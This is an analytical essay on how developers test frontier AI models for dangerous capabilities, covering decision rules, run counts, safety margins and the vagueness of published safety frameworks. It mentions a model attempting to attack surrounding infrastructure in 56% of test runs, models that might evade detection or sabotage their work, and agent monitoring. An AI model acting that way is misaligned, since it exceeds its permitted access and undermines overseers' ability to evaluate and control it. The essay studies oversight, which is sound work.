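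Weak testing can make any of the rules fail. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale of danger from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and two testing programmes that have few good tests above level 6. The better programme has about a 10% chance of never detecting that a system has crossed the threshold, even if the system reaches 10. The other programme's detection rate up to level 6 is a quarter as high, and its chance of missing the crossing is 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that tests well below the threshold can't replace tests just above it. The paper also describes how competition pushes companies to spend less on the hardest tests, which matter most here.

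A company that wants to release a model may also be tempted to choose favourable assumptions when estimating its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate each stage of an attack. An expert who estimates only the chance of getting past a company's defences, for instance, can't easily steer the final result.

### False alarms across many tests

Developers test for many dangers at once. If each of 40 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of setting off at least one, and will set off two on average. A company that delayed a release after any alarm would therefore delay most harmless models.

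Evaluators could require more evidence for each alarm, but this would make real dangers easier to miss. Suppose an automated judge flags every severe run and 1% of harmless runs across 40 tests of 50 runs each.

| Flagged runs needed for an alarm | Chance of any false alarm in 40 tests | Chance of catching a severe rate of 4% on one task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 72% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% |

Requiring four flags nearly eliminates false alarms, but a model as dangerous as model A would usually escape notice.

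Retesting works much better. If every alarm leads to a second, independent test that also has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model has about a 10% chance of setting off both alarms on at least one of the 40 tests. The developer would need to repeat only about two of the 40 tests for such a model. This is a strong practical argument for the alert rule.

If the developer has read the transcript and confirmed a genuine attack, the model carried out that attack no matter how many other tests were run. Multiple testing matters for unconfirmed flags and for estimates of rates. For example, if a developer picks out the task with the largest number of severe runs among 40 tasks, the observed rate on that task will probably be higher than the true rate.

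### Fixing the runs, the statistic and the margin together

Working backwards through the cost rule gives an acceptable severe rate for model A. If ten attackers make ten attempts each, and a severe run has a one in 50 chance of doing real damage, a 2.5% yearly probability of harm corresponds to a severe rate of about 1.3% per run. Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect approach, which uses a limit on risk to set a limit on what the model does in tests.

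The limit then determines the number of runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.3%, the developer needs about 222 runs without a severe result. With only 50 runs, it would have to raise the limit to 5.8% to pass, even if none of them were severe. Under the same assumptions, a 5.8% rate implies a yearly probability of harm of nearly 9%, more than three times the level at which safeguards are worth their cost.

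The developer also needs a safety margin, because attackers may find better prompts or tools than the evaluators did. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often leave such margins out. Halving the limit to 0.67% would allow for attackers who can double the model's success rate, and would raise the required number of harmless runs to 445.

A larger margin also holds back more acceptable models. A model with a true severe rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, has an 80% chance of completing 222 runs without a severe result, but only a 64% chance of completing 445. Koessler and colleagues advise larger margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Holding back a third of acceptable models may be reasonable when the risk is an attack on a hospital network, but probably not when it is the theft of passwords that users can reset.

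A developer has to set the statistic, the limit, the margin and the number of runs together, because changing any one of them affects the others. If it replaced the severe rate with the mean score, for example, it would need a different limit, and there would no longer be any particular reason to do 445 runs.

### Model A under the alert rule

Suppose the developer has adopted the alert rule with a limit of 0.67%. In the 12th of its 50 planned runs, model A scores 92, and a reviewer confirms that the attack was genuine. This triggers the alert, so the developer immediately turns on a filter that blocks hacking requests from everyone who already has access to the model, and postpones any wider release without the filter.

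It then completes the other 38 runs, because stopping at the first severe result would distort the estimated rate. One of them scores 92, which brings the total to two severe results in 50.

The next step is follow-up testing, which counts all the runs so far, so the developer can't start again after a bad batch. With two severe runs already on record, model A would need about 890 more runs, all harmless, to bring the upper bound on its rate of severe runs below 0.67%. Under the plan, one more confirmed severe run will end the attempt and make the safeguards permanent. Outside evaluators carry out the runs, each on a fresh copy of the network.

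If model A's true rate is 4%, the next severe run will take about 25 attempts on average. If it comes on the 31st, the developer records the capability threshold as crossed and releases the model only with permanent safeguards, after checking that they stop the attack. A dangerous model usually produces a severe run early, so the developer needs all 890 runs only for a model that may be below the limit. If those runs cost more than the safeguards, the developer can skip the runs and keep the safeguards.

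The other two rules would lead to the same restrictions on model A, but they differ in other cases.

| Result | Single-run rule | Upper-bound rule | Alert rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First severe run, with 38 runs left to do | Crossed | No decision yet | Temporary safeguards |
| Model A: 2 severe in 50 | Crossed | Crossed (upper bound 12.1%) | Temporary safeguards and more tests |
| Model B: 0 severe in 50 | Not crossed | Crossed (upper bound 5.8%) | No alert, but no rule-out until 445 harmless runs |
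| 2 severe in 50, then 890 harmless runs | Crossed | Not crossed | Alert cleared |

Model B shows why the absence of an alert shouldn't be treated as ruling out a rate of severe results above the limit. A model with a rate of 1.3%, twice the limit, would produce no severe results in 50 runs about half the time.

In the last row, the model carried out the attack twice, but its severe rate is probably only about 0.2%. Clearing the model is reasonable if attackers make ten attempts each, as in this example. But an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts on a private copy of the target would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, and only the single-run rule gives the right answer for that attacker.

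## What do developers' frameworks and public rules require?

Unlike the plan for model A, the frameworks that real developers publish rarely set a limit, a margin or a number of runs before testing begins. They mostly describe dangerous abilities in words and leave company staff to decide whether test results fit the description.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine define capability thresholds, and seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests.

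### Thresholds written in words

Of the twelve developers, METR names only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible enough for different models while understanding of the risks is still developing.

A threshold written in words can still imply a statistic. Google's framework defines one of its critical levels by the additional "expected harm" that a model's help with weapons would cause, which depends on how often that help succeeds. One of Meta's threat scenarios is that small groups with little skill can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols, and a single success can't establish consistency. OpenAI's highest hacking threshold instead concerns what a model "can" do, and one confirmed run is good evidence of that.

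Model A succeeded in two of 50 runs, so it can carry out its attack but doesn't do so consistently. Its classification could therefore depend on whether its developer's definition uses "can" or "consistently". The definitions also don't include a success rate above which a model counts as consistent.

Public rules give developers similar discretion. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define "measurable" risk tiers for each major risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities or estimates of risk. The measure doesn't prescribe a statistic.

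OpenAI interprets "measurable" loosely in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Code and with California law. The framework's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", but gives no rate for "reliably". OpenAI does call most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company can comply more easily if those promises are vague.

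### Elicitation, repeated runs and margins

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is most specific about elicitation. To approximate what a capable attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its highest settings and the best available scaffolds, but still treats the result as a lower bound.

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each automated test. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. If no test reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Otherwise, the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts. Senior management can reject the group's recommendations.

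This resembles the alert rule but lacks the commitments that make that rule hard to evade. The framework doesn't specify how many further runs a deep dive needs or what result would clear the model. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. It could estimate both rates, but the framework sets no target for either.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is the industry guidance that deals most directly with varying results. It describes emerging practice and is not binding. It recommends several runs with varied prompts and some "buffer room" in case elicitation techniques improve. It also suggests that developers treat results as valid for only a limited time. Results "may include error margins or confidence intervals", so intervals are optional, even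 though the Forum acknowledges that small differences in performance could change the conclusion.

The report warns that highly variable performance on similar tasks might indicate a problem with the assessment. Such variation is a good reason to read the transcripts, but tasks at the edge of a model's ability produce variable results even when the test works perfectly. A developer who took variation as a sign of a faulty test could therefore dismiss an outlier run that was the first evidence of a new ability.

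Anthropic's framework once specified a statistic. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined early signs of self-replication as a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks, according to a comment quoting it in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The commenter looked for the list in the appendix but instead found a description of how Anthropic would design the tests.

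Even with a list, the phrase would have been ambiguous. Suppose a model attempts each task ten times, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Its average success rate would be about 10%, well below the 50% threshold, but it should solve about 65% of the tasks at least once, which is above the threshold.

That version also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the models. In a review of its first year under the policy, reproduced on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment without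 stronger safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it gave no number for this margin.

The table shows what the main provisions of each framework specify. Developers may have more detailed internal plans.

| Framework | Statistic named | Number of runs | Interval required | What a single severe run triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None | Not given | No | Not stated. Reaching an indicative threshold leads to review by the advisory group |
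| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None | Not given | No, but "appropriate safety margins" | Not stated. OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule this out |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | None | Not given | No | Not stated. Anthropic weighs the evidence in a Risk Report |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | None | Not given | No | Not stated. Reaching an alert threshold leads to closer testing |
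| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | None, but tiers must be "measurable" | Not given | No | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum report | None | "Multiple" | Optional | Not stated. Developers may choose to test further |

None of these provisions would tell model A's developer what to do about two severe runs in 50.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

In practice, OpenAI often relies on a precautionary rule that lets it treat a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule that out. Like the upper-bound rule, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it uses judgement instead of a calculated bound.

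OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in cybersecurity and added the corresponding safeguards, while saying that it could not be certain the model had the capability. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Each of its three hacking tests measures one of these skills and has a "canary threshold". A model that misses any of these thresholds doesn't count as High, and GPT-5.4 Thinking met all three.

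The approach doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous, but it can still miss one that is. Suppose a model has High capability and a 90% chance of meeting each canary threshold. If the three results are independent, it meets all of them only 73% of the time, so the developer would wrongly rule out High capability in about one case in four. Low canary thresholds and lenient summaries such as pass@12 reduce this risk.

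The consistency test needs particular care because it uses pass@1. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, or 102 runs in total. Even if all the runs were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A score slightly below the canary threshold would therefore be poor grounds for a rule-out. A developer could correct for this by requiring the score plus its margin of error to fall below the threshold, but OpenAI's framework does not require this.

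OpenAI applied the same standard at its highest level, Critical, to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI based this statement on a few days of preliminary test results and on expert assessments.

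OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. This monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's response to Astra was less complete than its response to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High straight away, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only part of the work on Astra. The stricter controls may have counted as adequate, but outsiders can't check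 whether they did because the framework doesn't define the standard for Critical models.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

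Experts then tested the model on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. The model built one working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts these attacks took, but that hardly matters for judging whether Astra can carry them out. The announcement offers less support for another part of the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. It describes successes against one browser and one operating system, along with the two flaws from the benchmark. OpenAI may have more evidence that it hasn't published.

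The case suggests that "cannot rule out" works best as a temporary finding. It let OpenAI act before it had proof, and later tests resolved the uncertainty. But if the standard were applied literally, no model could ever be cleared, because no finite number of runs can rule out every success rate above zero. A developer still has to decide which rates are low enough to ignore.

### When the tests saturate

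A test saturates when models score so high that it can no longer separate safe ones from dangerous ones. Long before that point, developers can easily use low scores to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.4 Thinking partly because its models still did badly on some tests. One of these tests used 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day, and no model in the comparison scored above 8.33%.

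Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had already crossed most of the task thresholds that Anthropic used to help judge whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On a second suite of tasks, it scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6. That gap of 0.004 is far smaller than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical repeats of a coding benchmark, so another round of testing might have put the model below the threshold.

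Anthropic still ruled the capability out, based partly on its own judgement and a staff survey in which none of the 18 participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher. But even if they were a random sample of the technical staff, up to 15% of their colleagues could have disagreed. The participants also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. However, they had used it for real research, which may be better evidence than a score on tasks where recent models were already close to the maximum.

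The problem grew with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that this model didn't cross the threshold either, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic was adding a precaution without changing its finding.

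Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in biology. The company's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such trials finish.

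More runs wouldn't resolve this, because the uncertainty is now about what the model's score means for the real world rather than about the score itself. If a model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly, 1,000 further runs will measure that percentage more precisely without showing whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, therefore relies more on written argument. Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The policy requires outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances. An April update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

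This makes the company's reasoning easier to examine, but reviewers can only check a judgement if they can see the evidence for it. A Risk Report that described model A as "usually unable" to complete its attack would be accurate but nearly useless unless it also stated how many runs succeeded, out of how many attempted, and what elicitation was used.

### Does judgement let developers choose the convenient result?

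Critics think such frameworks commit developers to very little. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It says the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The same objection applies to test results. If a framework doesn't specify which statistic to report, model A's developer can report the mean and rule out that the model has reached the threshold, while a more cautious company with the same runs and the same framework reports the maximum.

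Such choices also affect real results. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the expert baseline of 80% if refusals counted as successes and fell short if they didn't. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as High in biology anyway. A developer that published only one figure could have chosen whether its model appeared to beat the baseline.

Leaving out the number of runs creates a similar problem. Before Astra's release, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs. With 20 runs, Astra's true rate could be as high as 14%, but with 300 it would probably be below 1%.

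Developers mainly reply that fixed cut-offs go out of date. ExploitBench supports this argument, since a perfect score on a test that the model may have seen in training is weak evidence of the model's capability. A framework written around that benchmark would have needed immediate revision. OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

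Developers also argue that a decision must rest on several kinds of evidence. The expert tests of Astra revealed more about its abilities than another benchmark score could have. A rule based only on the benchmark might have classified the model too late or for the wrong reason.

These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark score into a document meant to last for years, but much weaker reasons to leave the choice of statistic open once testing begins. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds in advance. It could publish them before each round of tests, along with the number of runs and the summary statistic it will use. The tests could then change with every model, but the company couldn't choose the statistic after seeing the scores. It could still use its judgement to overrule the result, and readers would know that it had.

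Developers have sometimes used their latitude to add safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability without proof that it had reached that level, and Anthropic says it added safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold. With Opus 4.5, however, Anthropic used judgement to rule out that the model had crossed one.

Developers can stay cautious more easily when safeguards cost little. Anthropic says that it could add its current level of safeguards at reasonable cost, but warns that the protections it once planned for more capable models may be impossible for one company to provide alone. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more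 protective than the competitor. If the competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very few of its own.
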